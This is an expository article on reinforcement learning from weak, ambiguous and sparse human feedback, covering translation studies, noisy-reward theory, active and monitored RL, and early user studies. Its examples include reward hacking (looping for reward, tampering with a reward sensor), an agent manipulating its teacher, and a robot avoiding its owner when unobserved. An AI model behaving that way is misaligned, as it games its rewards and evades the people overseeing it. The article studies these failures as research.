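# Reinforcement Learning from Weak, Ambiguous and Sparse Human Feedback, and Why Success in Games Does Not Carry Over

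## What a game score gives a learner and what a human teacher gives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. In supervised learning, the more common method, people supply a right answer for each training example and the program learns to reproduce it. A reinforcement learner instead acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to make higher rewards more likely. The method became famous through games, where software computes the reward, but it is much harder to apply when the reward has to come from a person's judgement.

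### How a reinforcement learner works

The learner, called the agent, acts on an environment. At each step the agent observes a state, such as the position of the stones on a board, and chooses an action, such as a move. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number and may be zero. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy. The policy is usually a probability distribution over the actions available in a state, such as 0.7 for one move and 0.3 for another, and the agent learns by changing these probabilities.

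The agent's aim is a high total over time, and a single large reward may be worth giving up for it. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define the return of one run of play, τ, as the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ is the reward for the second, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. The best policy has the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the runs the policy might produce.

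An agent that always repeats whichever action has brought the most reward so far may never discover a better one. So it has to explore by trying actions whose value it does not yet know. In one simple method, the agent usually takes the best action it knows, but with some small probability takes a random one. Many of those random actions will be bad, and someone may suffer the consequences.

Machine translation fits the same scheme. The state is the source sentence plus the words written so far, the action is the next word, and the only reward may be one judgement of the finished sentence.

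### What a game supplies

In July 2019 the computational linguist Stefan Riezler explained in Heidelberg University's *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* why success in games might not carry over to such tasks. His examples were programs that had reached human or superhuman level at Atari video games and at Go, where they eventually learned by playing against themselves with no human supervision. He wrote that rewards in games are "unambiguous, accurate, and plentiful", while the signals of human teachers can be "ambiguous, misdirected, sparse". He thought the game environment could be called an unfair advantage, though he did not want to belittle the results, and he concluded that researchers should look for comparable advantages to give to agents that learn from people. He wrote this before human ratings became a routine part of training chatbots.

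The advantage has several parts:

- The reward is exact. The rules of Go settle who won, and a program that scores the same final board twice gets the same result. Translation has no such function. As Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, point out, a sentence has many correct translations, and people judge each of them differently depending on context and on who they are.
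- The agent can ask for a reward as often as it likes, for little more than the price of the computing. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, describe the data from a simulated environment as "effectively unlimited".
- Exploration does no harm. A Go program can lose a million games against itself and nobody is worse off. A company that lets its translation system experiment shows its customers bad translations.
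- The game restarts. The program can set up the same position again and try another move. A person who uses a translation service judges the one translation on the screen and moves on.
- The score does not react to the learner. Ten points are ten points for a beginner and for a champion. Human trainers may instead judge an action against what the agent usually does, so that the same action earns less praise as the agent improves. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a training method, COACH, that builds in exactly this assumption. They also report a worry that an agent might learn to manipulate its teacher into giving feedback that is easier to earn.

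Riezler's word "accurate" needs a qualification, because a game score measures exactly what somebody programmed, which can differ from what they wanted. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, describes a boat that got stuck in a loop collecting rewards and never learned to complete its task. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. "Plentiful" also needs a qualification. In Go, the result arrives only when the game is over, so nearly every move receives a reward of zero, and feedback is plentiful only because the learner can keep playing more games.

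### Four defects of human feedback

Weak feedback gives some indication of how good an output was without showing the right output. Riezler gives the example of a translation student whose teacher occasionally provides a model answer but mostly tells her how well she did. From these assessments she cannot work out the correct translation or how a different attempt would have fared. A game score is also weak, since losing at Go does not show the agent which move it should have played. Weakness alone therefore cannot explain why games are easier. A game makes up for it because its score is exact and the agent can play many times, whereas a human teacher can offer little exactness or repetition.

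Ambiguous feedback fits several readings of what the teacher meant. In 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues asked their raters what was hard about scoring translations on a five-point scale. The raters mainly complained about having to weigh different kinds of error against each other and having to score long sentences with only a few errors, but essential ones. A score of two might therefore mean many small errors or one serious error.

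Misdirected feedback reflects something other than the quality the learner is meant to improve. For example, eBay once asked shoppers to rate machine translations of product titles on a five-star scale. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) analysed the ratings in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* and could not rule out that shoppers were responding to the product photo, the product, or how their purchase had gone.

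One of their examples is a packet of bean seeds in three varieties: yellow Berggold, Purple King and green Top Crop. Users rated the Spanish translation of the title 1.0 on average, while bilingual annotators rated it 4.66. The users may have been rating the beans instead of the translation. But the translation also moved the word "King" from the purple variety to the end of the title, which a gardener might mind and an annotator might overlook. The one-star rating fits both explanations, so someone training a model on it cannot tell whether it is misdirected feedback or a valid complaint.

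Sparse feedback covers only a small share of the agent's actions or possible outputs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) gives the example of a translation system with a vocabulary of 30,000 units and outputs up to 100 units long, which has 30,000¹⁰⁰ possible outputs for each input. Most of these are gibberish, and prior training on human translations steers the system away from them, but the user still judges only one. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a player learns only what the lever she pulled paid out, not what other levers would have paid.

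### One sentence, five judgements

How much harm these defects do depends on the form in which people give their feedback. In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), ten students, most of them training as translators or interpreters, corrected and marked machine translations of English talks into German. The system translated one sentence, "It was a thick forest," as "Es war ein dicker Wald." Four of the five words are fine, but *dick* describes a thick book or a fat cat, and a thick forest is *dicht* (dense). The correction below comes from the study's data; the other four judgements are hypothetical.

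The student corrected the sentence to "Es handelte sich um einen dichten Wald", a wordier way of saying that it was a dense forest. Training then raises the probability of each word in the correction, given the words before it. This gives the learner a suitable word for the forest, which no marking or score could have supplied. But the student also replaced "war ein", which was already correct, and the data doesn't distinguish the necessary change from the matter of taste. Kreutzer and colleagues call this over-editing, and it was common. Students left 0.29% of sentences untouched when correcting, against 26.2% when marking. Even corrections, the most informative kind of feedback, can leave errors in place. The system had turned the software name "cadnano" into "Caboano", and the corrected version still had "Caboano".

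**A marking of the correct words.** The teacher marks "Es", "war", "ein" and "Wald" and leaves "dicker" unmarked. In the scheme that Kreutzer and Riezler (2019), in *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, use, each marked word gets a reward of 1 and each unmarked word a 0, and training maximises

δ₁ log p(word 1) + δ₂ log p(word 2) + …

where δ is the word's reward and p the probability that the system gives the word in its context. A word with a reward of 0 drops out of the sum, so nothing pushes its probability down directly. In the 2020 study Kreutzer and colleagues found it better to give wrong words a negative reward, for instance −0.5. The learner now knows where the mistake is and still has to find the replacement by itself. Markings also have a blind spot, since nobody can mark a word that is not there. The system translated "They would ordinarily support fish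 and other wildlife" without "ordinarily", and the annotators had no means of pointing that out.

**A five-point rating.** Suppose a rater gives the forest sentence a 3, "neither good nor bad". That one number covers all five words, and the simplest form of training gives "Wald" as much credit or blame as "dicker". The score also depends on how strict the rater is. If the same person rates many sentences, researchers can correct for strictness by measuring each score against that person's own average and spread. To turn scores into rewards, Kreutzer and colleagues describe a linear mapping of the five points onto the range from 0 to 1, under which a 3 becomes 0.5. This reward is positive, so naive training makes the faulty sentence more likely. Subtracting the average reward so far fixes this, because a sentence that scores below average then becomes less likely.

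**A comparison.** The rater sees "Es war ein dicker Wald" next to "Es war ein dichter Wald" and picks the latter. To turn such choices into rewards, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is

1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

where R is the reward of each output. If A's reward is higher by 1, the model predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. Only the difference enters the formula. Add 10 to both rewards and the prediction stays the same, so comparisons can establish which translation is better and roughly by how much, but never whether either is any good. A tie makes this plain, because the rater who ticks "no preference" may have seen two excellent translations or two useless ones. In the forest example the two sentences differ in a single word, so the choice happens to locate the error. Most pairs differ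 in several places at once. Kaufmann and colleagues consider comparisons generally easier to supply than ratings, although in the 2018 translation study raters agreed with one another about equally little on both.

Someone reads the German sentence and clicks the copy button. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that providers could count copying or sharing an unchanged translation as a positive signal and editing it as a negative one. This feedback is implicit, because the person did not mean to teach anyone anything. They may have copied the sentence because it was good enough, because they know no German and could not see the mistake, or because "fat forest" amused them. To infer quality from a click, the researcher has to assume something about why people click. In a second part of the eBay study, Kreutzer and colleagues assumed that shoppers who type a search really want the product, and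 that they are likely to be satisfied with a translated title that repeats the words of their query. That seems reasonable for a shop, but it would be no use for someone reading the transcript of a talk.

From corrections to clicks, feedback generally takes people less effort and leaves the learner more to guess. A correction took about five times as long as a marking in the 2020 study, and a click takes the user no extra time. This order is only rough. A comparison needs a second translation, which an ordinary translation service does not display, and a marking shows which word is wrong, which a single comparison of two very different sentences would not reveal. Kaufmann and colleagues classify feedback by whether it concerns a whole output or a step of it, whether it concerns one output or several, whether the person only observes or also produces something, and whether the person gives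 it deliberately. Their catalogue includes many other kinds of feedback, such as written advice, facial expressions and the emergency stop on a robot.

### Feedback as help and feedback as the goal

Studies of human feedback cover two different situations, which the literature often conflates. In the first, a reward already exists and people help the agent reach it sooner, which Taylor calls human-accelerated learning. A pilot might demonstrate how to fly a plane, or a layperson might praise and scold the agent as it practises. A teacher's mistake need not ruin the result, because the agent can still use the reward to correct it. In the second, the agent has only the person's judgement to learn from. If the teacher consistently prefers the wrong thing, the agent adopts it as the goal and has nothing to check it against.

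In his Heidelberg University post, Riezler limits his argument to settings where human feedback is the only reward. His examples are online advertising and a translation system that starts from ordinary supervised training and then adapts to one user through that user's reactions. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise exclude from their survey any work in which human guidance only supplements a given objective. If human hints halve the training time of an agent that also learns from a game score, the experiment has not tested whether human judgement could replace the score.

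Riezler counts the work of Knox and Stone (2009) and of Christiano and colleagues (2017) among the studies that use people to speed up learning, but Kaufmann and colleagues treat the 2017 work as an early instance of feedback that defines the goal. Kaufmann and colleagues seem to be right. In their 2018 rating study, Kreutzer, Riezler and colleagues describe both works as learning a reward function from human feedback and then training an agent on it. The older experiments therefore bear on Riezler's question more directly than he acknowledges in his post.

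Taylor points out that people write every reward function, including those of games, so in a sense all reinforcement learning depends on human judgement. For a game, somebody made that judgement once, in advance, and turned it into code that anyone can inspect and run again, whereas a rater makes a new judgement for every output.

### The obstacles outside games

Riezler was not alone in asking why reinforcement learning had made so little headway outside simulations. A few months earlier Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain and DeepMind, had published a list of nine obstacles:

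1. The agent often has to learn from fixed logs that an earlier controller, human or automatic, left behind.
2. It has to learn on the real system from few samples. A single step can last from an hour to several months.
3. States and actions are numerous and continuous, as with the sensors and actuators that cool a data centre.
4. There are safety limits that the agent should never or only rarely violate, even while it is still learning.
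5. Parts of the situation are hidden or keep changing. Pumps wear out, and a recommender system cannot observe what its users are thinking.
6. The reward function is unspecified, has several objectives, or has to take account of risk. Owners often have no clear picture of what they want, and discover that they cared about one measure after the agent has optimised another.
7. Operators want to understand what the policy does and why.
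8. The agent has to decide at the speed of the system, which for a recommender means milliseconds.
9. Sensors, actuators or rewards come with long delays.

Riezler accepted that these obstacles matter for robots and control systems, but he complained that the list badly understates the human factor in interactive learning. He noted that much of the list also applies to a translation system that learns from its users, which has few samples, an enormous space of outputs and no agreed definition of quality. But he objected to the suggested remedies. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest starting the agent off with expert demonstrations to save samples, and inferring an unstated reward from demonstrations. In translation, a demonstration is a finished translation by a competent person, and learning from feedback was supposed to make that expensive work unnecessary.

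The complaint is fair as far as teachers go. People appear on the list as owners who commission a system, operators who want explanations, and users whom it serves. The nearest thing to a human teacher is the user of a recommender system, whose response to a recommended item supplies the reward. The discussion covers the delay in that response, which may take weeks, but not whether the response means what the designers think it means. The accompanying test bed is a simulated walking figure whose rewards come from the distance it moves and the energy it uses, both of which the simulator computes exactly. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) later turned the challenges into an open-source suite, again of continuous control tasks.

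The 2019 paper does urge engineers to work closely with product owners and other experts on formulating the reward. In its account, people mainly specify the goal before training starts. That suits a cooling plant, where the owner can eventually write down how much energy a degree of cooling is worth. But a user who wants translations to sound right to her has no such formula and can only react to the sentences one at a time.

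## What theory says about noisy, ambiguous and costly feedback

A user who can only react to translations one at a time still gives the learner some information. To work out how much, a theorist has to assume how her reactions relate to what she values, and the results depend heavily on that assumption. Random mistakes only slow the learner down, but mistakes that follow an unknown pattern can prevent it from finding the right answer, however many reactions it collects.

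### Random errors cost labels

Suppose a company wants to know which of two translation systems is better and asks people to say of each translation whether it is good, yes or no. A share p of a system's translations really is good. Raters give the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the translation, so the share of yes answers is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If the true shares of the two systems differ by d, the shares of yes answers differ by only (1 − 2e)d. The errors shrink the gap but do little to the scatter. The average of n yes/no answers has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the share of yes answers, and this stays close to 0.5/√n as long as q is near one half. To be as sure of the result as before, the company has to shrink the standard error by the same factor as the gap. Since the standard error falls only with the square root of n, the number of labels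 has to grow by a factor of about

1/(1 − 2e)²

The last column of the table below applies this to two systems, one whose translations are good 55% of the time and one whose translations are good 45% of the time, for a company that wants the gap between them to be two standard errors.

| Share of wrong answers | Multiplier | Labels per system |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 200 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 313 |
| 20% | 2.78 | 556 |
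| 30% | 6.25 | 1,250 |
| 40% | 25 | 5,000 |
| 50% | infinite | no number is enough |

The multiplier is higher when nearly all translations are good or nearly all are bad, because labeling errors then also increase the variance of the labels. For systems that translate correctly about 90% of the time, a 10% labeling error rate multiplies the number of labels needed by about 2.6.

All this assumes that errors in different answers are independent, but a person asked about the same sentence ten times will probably repeat her mistake. It also assumes, more dangerously, that raters are equally likely to be wrong about every translation.

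### Errors that depend on the output

Suppose system A still produces good translations 55% of the time, and raters judge its output without mistakes. System B's translations are good only 45% of the time, but they are so fluent that raters accept 40% of the bad ones. B then gets yes answers for 45% + 0.4 × 55% = 67% of its output and beats A. If the company collects equally many labels for both systems, only 11% of them are wrong, compared with 30% in the earlier case, where the errors only made it need six times as many labels. Yet with 200 labels per system, the company picks the worse system about 99 times in 100, and more labels make that mistake even more likely.

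Between these two cases lies one that a learner can correct, where the errors depend on how good the output truly is and on nothing else. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, describe such errors with a confusion matrix, which lists for each true reward the probability of each reward that the learner may see in its place. For yes/no feedback it has four entries:

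| | Learner sees "good" | Learner sees "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Output is good | 1 − e₊ | e₊ |
| Output is bad | e₋ | 1 − e₋ |

If a good output is worth 1 and a bad one 0, the learner replaces every "good" with (1 − e₋)/(1 − e₊ − e₋) and every "bad" with −e₋/(1 − e₊ − e₋). When both error rates are 30%, "good" becomes 1.75 and "bad" becomes −0.75. A good output then earns 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1 on average, and a bad one earns 0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0, so the averages match the true values. With more than two grades, the learner multiplies the list of true reward values by the inverse of the matrix.

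This rescaling doesn't change which of two outputs looks better when each is judged once, but it matters when an agent acts repeatedly. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the task, and 0 for every other step, and 30% of the rewards are flipped. An agent that waits next to the goal receives an average of 0.3 per step, which adds up to 3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Finishing gives an average of only 0.7, so the agent learns never to finish. After the correction, waiting averages 0 per step and finishing averages 1.

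With three or more grades, errors can also reverse the order of individual outputs. For example, raters might always recognise a mediocre translation (worth 0.5) but mistake a brilliant, unusual one (worth 1) for an error 60% of the time and give it 0. The brilliant translation then averages 0.4 and ranks below the mediocre one. Someone who knows the error rates can correct even this by counting every observed 1 as 2.5. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals, and also allows for errors that change which policy is best.

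Correcting the rewards increases the number of samples needed, because 1.75 and −0.75 vary more widely than 1 and 0. Wang and Liu's group proved that a version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, needs at most on the order of 1/det(C)² times as many samples as it would with true rewards, where det(C) is the determinant of the confusion matrix. For symmetric yes/no errors, det(C) equals (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, so the bound contains the same multiplier as the company's survey. The proof assumes that the learner can sample any action in any state at any time, which is possible in a simulator but not with customers.

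The method also needs the matrix, which Wang and colleagues estimate by observing the reward for the same state and action many times and treating the aggregate as the truth. This works only if the true reward never varies. It also requires repeated judgements of the same output, whereas a translation on a website may get one rating or none. If most raters share a mistake, the procedure treats that mistake as the truth. In the published experiments, average scores on five Atari games rose by 84.6% with an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% with an error rate of 30%, but the noise was artificial and of the kind the method assumes. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) applied the two-rate correction to an automatic judge, whose error rates they could measure on held-out tasks with known outcomes. They gained 5.1 percentage points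 over uncorrected rewards.

### When no observation can settle the question

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies reward errors that may differ from state to state in unknown ways. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper measures an agent by its regret, the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knew the situation from the start.

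The proof of the impossibility result pairs each world with a second one in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same numbers. Because the agent can't tell the two worlds apart, it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. An agent that earns 80 points in 100 steps in one world therefore earns 20 in the other. It follows that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. A robot that suspects the shower reading is false and bakes cakes instead can't rule out that the reward for cakes is the false one.

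The proof assumes that every reward function and every corruption function is possible. Human feedback isn't that arbitrary, and Everitt and colleagues themselves call the result unsurprising, since under this assumption the observed reward has no connection with the true one. Their next theorem is more troubling. It assumes that the designers can guarantee that some states are free of corruption, that the number of corrupt states among the rest is limited, and that the environment is easy to move around in and full of good states. Even so, they could construct cases where an agent loses nearly all the reward it could have had. Two states are corrupt in these cases, and the agent settles on one that is really the worst, while the other looks worst but is really the best. An agent that treats observed rewards as evidence about the true ones fails as badly as one that takes them at face value,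 because it can't tell from its observations which states are corrupt.

An agent can overcome false rewards if it can learn about a state from other sources. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it observes a state's reward only while in that state. If it can also get reports on the state from elsewhere, and at most q sources give false reports, then a majority vote among more than 2q sources identifies the true reward. A single report from a source known to be safe is also enough. The reports might be stories, a supervisor's own actions, or an occasional careful evaluation. Everitt and colleagues also suggest quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among the options that look good instead of always taking the one that looks best. This helps when genuinely good states far outnumber corrupt ones.

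The vote works because a broken sensor corrupts what the agent observes in one place but not in others. A rater who is fooled by fluent mistranslations has that weakness everywhere, and if her colleagues share it, a majority of them can be wrong together. Everitt and colleagues accept that human misjudgement probably needs different assumptions. The eBay bean seeds example shows how hard it is to choose the safe source in practice, since the bilingual annotators may have been the ones who missed the misplaced "King".

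### Correct feedback with two readings

A trainer who makes no errors can still mislead an agent. For example, suppose an agent starts three steps from a goal in a corridor. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step back, and the session ends when the agent reaches the goal. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the agent reads the feedback as reward, it compares totals. Walking straight to the goal earns

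1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

Going one step forward, one step back, and so on for ever earns

1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.6561 + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The agent therefore earns more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. It earns even more, a return of about 5.74, by walking to the last step before the goal and pacing there. It would finish only if the discount factor were below about 0.62, because future praise would then count for too little to make pacing the better choice.

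If the agent instead treats each signal as a judgment of the action just taken, it chooses the action the trainer approves of most in its current position. Moving forward gets 1 and moving back gets 0, so it walks to the goal. Knox and Stone's TAMER, a 2009 framework for learning from a live trainer, is built roughly on this reading. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) note in *Active Reinforcement Learning* that TAMER usually takes the human's signals to describe the value of an action, including its consequences, rather than the immediate reward. The trainer therefore has to do the planning. If she praises a step that looks promising but leads to a dead end, the agent takes it, whereas an agent that adds up true rewards could discover the mistake itself. Which of the two readings people intend is an empirical question.

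A trainer who knows that her agent adds up rewards can prevent the pacing by giving −1 for each step back. Going back and forth then earns 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − … ≈ 0.53, well below 2.71. There is also a general recipe, called potential shaping. The designer gives each state a potential Φ and pays, for a move from state s to state s′, a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the three steps forward earn bonuses of 1.2, 1.1 and 1, and a step back from distance 2 to distance 3 earns −0.7. After discounting, every run from the starting position collects exactly 3, whether the agent reaches the goal, paces back and forth or wanders off. The bonus therefore can't make looping more rewarding than reaching the goal, or the reverse, so this kind of bonus is safe only where another reward defines the task.

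### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons seem to avoid the question of what a number means, because the person only has to choose. When people compare whole runs of behaviour, the returns G(A) and G(B) replace the rewards in the Bradley–Terry model, and a number β describes how reliably people pick the better run. The probability that a person prefers A is then

exp(βG(A)) / (exp(βG(A)) + exp(βG(B)))

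When β is 0, people choose at random, and when it is very high, they almost never err. When β is 1, a difference of 1 again leads people to the better choice 73% of the time, a difference of 2 does so 88% of the time, and a difference of 5 more than 99% of the time.

The researcher can use the mistakes to work out how much better one run is than another. If 73% of answers favour A over B, the formula implies that A is better by 1. If everybody always chose the better run, she would learn only the order of the runs, which isn't enough to choose between actions when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a cautious action might always lead to a middling result, while a bold one is equally likely to lead to a good result or a bad one. If good, middling and bad results are worth 10, 1 and 0, the bold action is better, with an average of 5. If they are worth 10, 9 and 0, the cautious action is better.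 Perfectly reliable comparisons would rank the three results the same way in both cases.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains unknown even with unlimited data. They call a reward function partially identifiable when several versions of it fit everything the learner could ever observe. For comparisons the answer depends on what people compare:

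- If people compare fragments of any length, including single steps and "nothing at all", and choose exactly as the formula predicts, the data fix the reward of every step that can occur. The empty fragment provides a zero point, which ordinary comparisons of two outputs lack.
- If they compare only complete runs from the start, potential shaping also remains undetermined, as long as all starting states have the same potential. In the corridor the bonus added 3 to every run, so nobody who compares whole runs could detect it. Likewise, people who compare finished translations leave open how the reward is spread over the words.
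- If they never make mistakes, the scale of the rewards is undetermined as well, and some further distortions may be.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. An agent that will work in the same environment needs only the best policy, and neither potential shaping nor multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes which policy is best. But error-free comparisons can also leave the relative sizes of the gaps between results unknown, and the best policy can depend on those sizes, as in the example of the bold and cautious actions.

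The gaps matter more when the environment changes. Comparisons give no information about steps that couldn't happen during training, and a new environment may make those steps possible. The problem is worse for rewards inferred from an expert's demonstrations. If an action leads to outcome X or Y with equal probability, the expert's behaviour reveals at most the average of the two rewards, say 0.5. X might be worth 1 and Y 0, or X 0 and Y 1. If the action always leads to X in the new environment, its value could be 1, 0 or any other number. Skalse and colleagues proved that in this setting the learned reward can take any value for actions whose consequences have changed.

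These results assume endless repetitions of every comparison and people who choose exactly according to the formula. Skalse and colleagues warn that the results for noisy comparisons depend very heavily on the precise form of the noise, which people are unlikely to fit perfectly. One way people depart from it is by having different tastes. Suppose 73% of readers always prefer a formal translation and 27% always prefer a casual one. Nobody has made a mistake, but a learner that applies the model infers a single reward function in which formality is worth 1, and this describes neither group. Even with only one person, the learner can't determine the scale of the rewards without knowing β, because doubling β and halving all the rewards leaves every prediction unchanged.

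### When each answer costs something

So far, the learner has received its feedback at no cost. In active reinforcement learning, which Krueger and colleagues first presented at a workshop in 2016, the agent chooses an action at every step and decides whether to observe the reward. Each observation incurs a query cost c. The agent tries to maximise the sum of all rewards, observed or not, minus all query costs.

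Take 100 rounds and two actions. One is known to be worth 0.5 each time. The other is always worth 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise always worth 0. Without asking, the agent should stick to the known action and collect 50. If it tries the unknown action once and pays to see the result, it can expect

- 0.3 from the trial itself,
- 0.3 × 99 = 29.7 from the chance that the action is good and fills the other 99 rounds,
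- 0.7 × 49.5 = 34.65 from the chance that it is bad and the agent returns to the known action.

The total is 64.65, so asking is worthwhile if the query subtracts less than 14.65 from it. With T rounds left, the break-even amount is 0.15T − 0.35, which is 1.15 for ten rounds and negative for two. If a system learns from one occasional user, she may not stay long enough for the benefit to outweigh the trouble of answering.

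Noise can make a single answer worthless. If answers are wrong 30% of the time, a positive answer raises the probability that the action is good from 0.3 to exactly 0.5, where it only ties with the known action, and a negative answer lowers it. The agent therefore gains nothing by acting on either answer. It could ask again after a positive answer and switch permanently if the second is also positive. This plan gains about 3.9 before query costs and breaks even when each query costs about 2.76. But if the teacher would repeat the same mistake, the second answer adds nothing either, and the agent should never ask.

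With several actions of uncertain value, the exact calculation soon becomes impractical, but Krueger and colleagues established that when the situation doesn't change between rounds, the best strategy is to ask for feedback for a while and then stop for good. A round without a query teaches the agent nothing about the rewards and leaves fewer rounds in which to use an answer, so if a query isn't worth its cost now, it won't be later. They also classed the problem as harder than the ordinary bandit. Over n rounds, the unavoidable worst-case loss grows like n^(2/3) instead of √n, or about 464 against 100 for 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. The extra loss comes from telling apart two nearly equal actions. In an ordinary bandit, trying the slightly worse one loses almost no reward, but here the agent incurs the full query cost every time it observes a reward.

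The paper's rule of thumb for bandits estimates how many more queries it would take to change which action the agent rates best. The agent queries only if their total cost is below a set multiple of the loss it expects from committing to an action now. In simulations, the rule never quite beat the alternatives, but it handled different query costs better. Looking only one query ahead fails because a single answer rarely changes which action the agent rates best, so the agent stops querying too early.

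When actions lead to new states, the agent can also save queries by considering which answers would affect its decisions. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so there is no point in asking what that position is worth. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) relates such problems to decision processes in which the agent's uncertainty is part of the state, so that it can plan its queries along with its actions.

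Krueger and colleagues assume that every question carries the same penalty, that the answer comes immediately, and that the agent can ask only about the action it just took. They concede that keeping a person on call is itself costly and that an agent may act too fast for anyone to answer in time. A teacher also gets tired or bored, so the fiftieth question may take her more effort than the first and get a worse answer.

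### When the teacher is out of the room

An agent can't always get feedback, even if it accepts a penalty for requesting it. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot whose owner approves of clean dishes and disapproves of spilled water. When she is out, the robot gets no feedback, but spilling water is just as bad. If the robot treated the missing feedback as a reward of zero, it would learn that spilling water is bad only when she is present, and it might start avoiding her.

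To prevent this, Parisi and colleagues split the problem into two linked processes. The environment produces a true reward for every action, and the monitor determines what the agent sees, which may be a number or a blank. The monitor has its own states, such as whether the owner is at home, and the agent can affect them by, for example, asking her to look or moving to a room with a camera. These actions may carry a penalty, which counts as a negative reward from the monitor. The agent has to maximise the sum of the monitor's rewards and the true rewards, including true rewards it never sees. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent's yes-or-no decision always determines whether it sees the reward.

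Missing feedback also differs from the sparse rewards of a game such as Go, where the program sees a reward of zero after each move until the game ends, and that zero is correct. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) uses a small grid world to show how an agent may have to act to see its rewards. The agent must walk to a button to switch monitoring on, and it then receives a penalty for as long as monitoring stays on.

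The usual way to make an agent explore fails when an action's reward can stay hidden. Many algorithms add a bonus to each action's estimated reward so that the agent tries actions whose rewards it has seldom observed. The bonus shrinks with each observation, for example in proportion to 1/√N after N of them. If the reward never becomes visible, N stays at zero, the bonus never shrinks, and the agent keeps trying the action forever.

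Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, therefore make the agent assume the worst about rewards it has never seen. In their illustration, one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees the outcome of the third. After enough attempts, it gives up on that path and takes the gold. Pessimism alone would also make the agent avoid actions whose rewards are merely hard to observe, so a separate part of the algorithm makes it try to observe every reward it can. They proved that the number of steps needed to learn the best behaviour under the worst-case assumption grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and they call this the first such guarantee for a finite amount of experience. The agent may still miss the treasure. If all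 rewards stay hidden, no algorithm can help, a case that *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) classes as hopeless.

Kazemipour and colleagues assume that the monitor is truthful, meaning it either shows the true reward or hides it. A polite owner who praises a badly washed plate violates this assumption. Even honest people can mislead the agent if their opinion affects whether they give feedback. Suppose half of a translation service's customers are satisfied, and that 5% of the satisfied customers and 20% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating. An agent that averages the ratings it sees will estimate that only 20% of customers are satisfied, and it can't correct this estimate without knowing how much more likely dissatisfied customers are to leave a rating.

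## Studies of how people give feedback

Researchers have studied how people use feedback by giving volunteers an agent to train and recording what the volunteers did. In some experiments the agent learned, and in others it followed a fixed script because the research was about the teacher. Such studies are needed because theory alone can't show what a trainer means by her praise, or how much more often dissatisfied customers leave ratings than satisfied ones.

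### Praise and guidance in the kitchen game

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven, in a world of about 10,000 states. At any time, the players could send it a number between −1 and 1, but no instructions. They could attach the number to an object by clicking on it. The robot learned by ordinary Q-learning, which treated every number as a reward for the current state and ignored the object. Each person played for as long as they thought necessary and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task the robot then completed alone.

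On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of the session, well before the robot behaved correctly, so they were not just responding to its improvement. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players wanted to encourage the robot, and some players said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from praise. Players may also have given up on negative rewards because the robot showed no immediate reaction to them.

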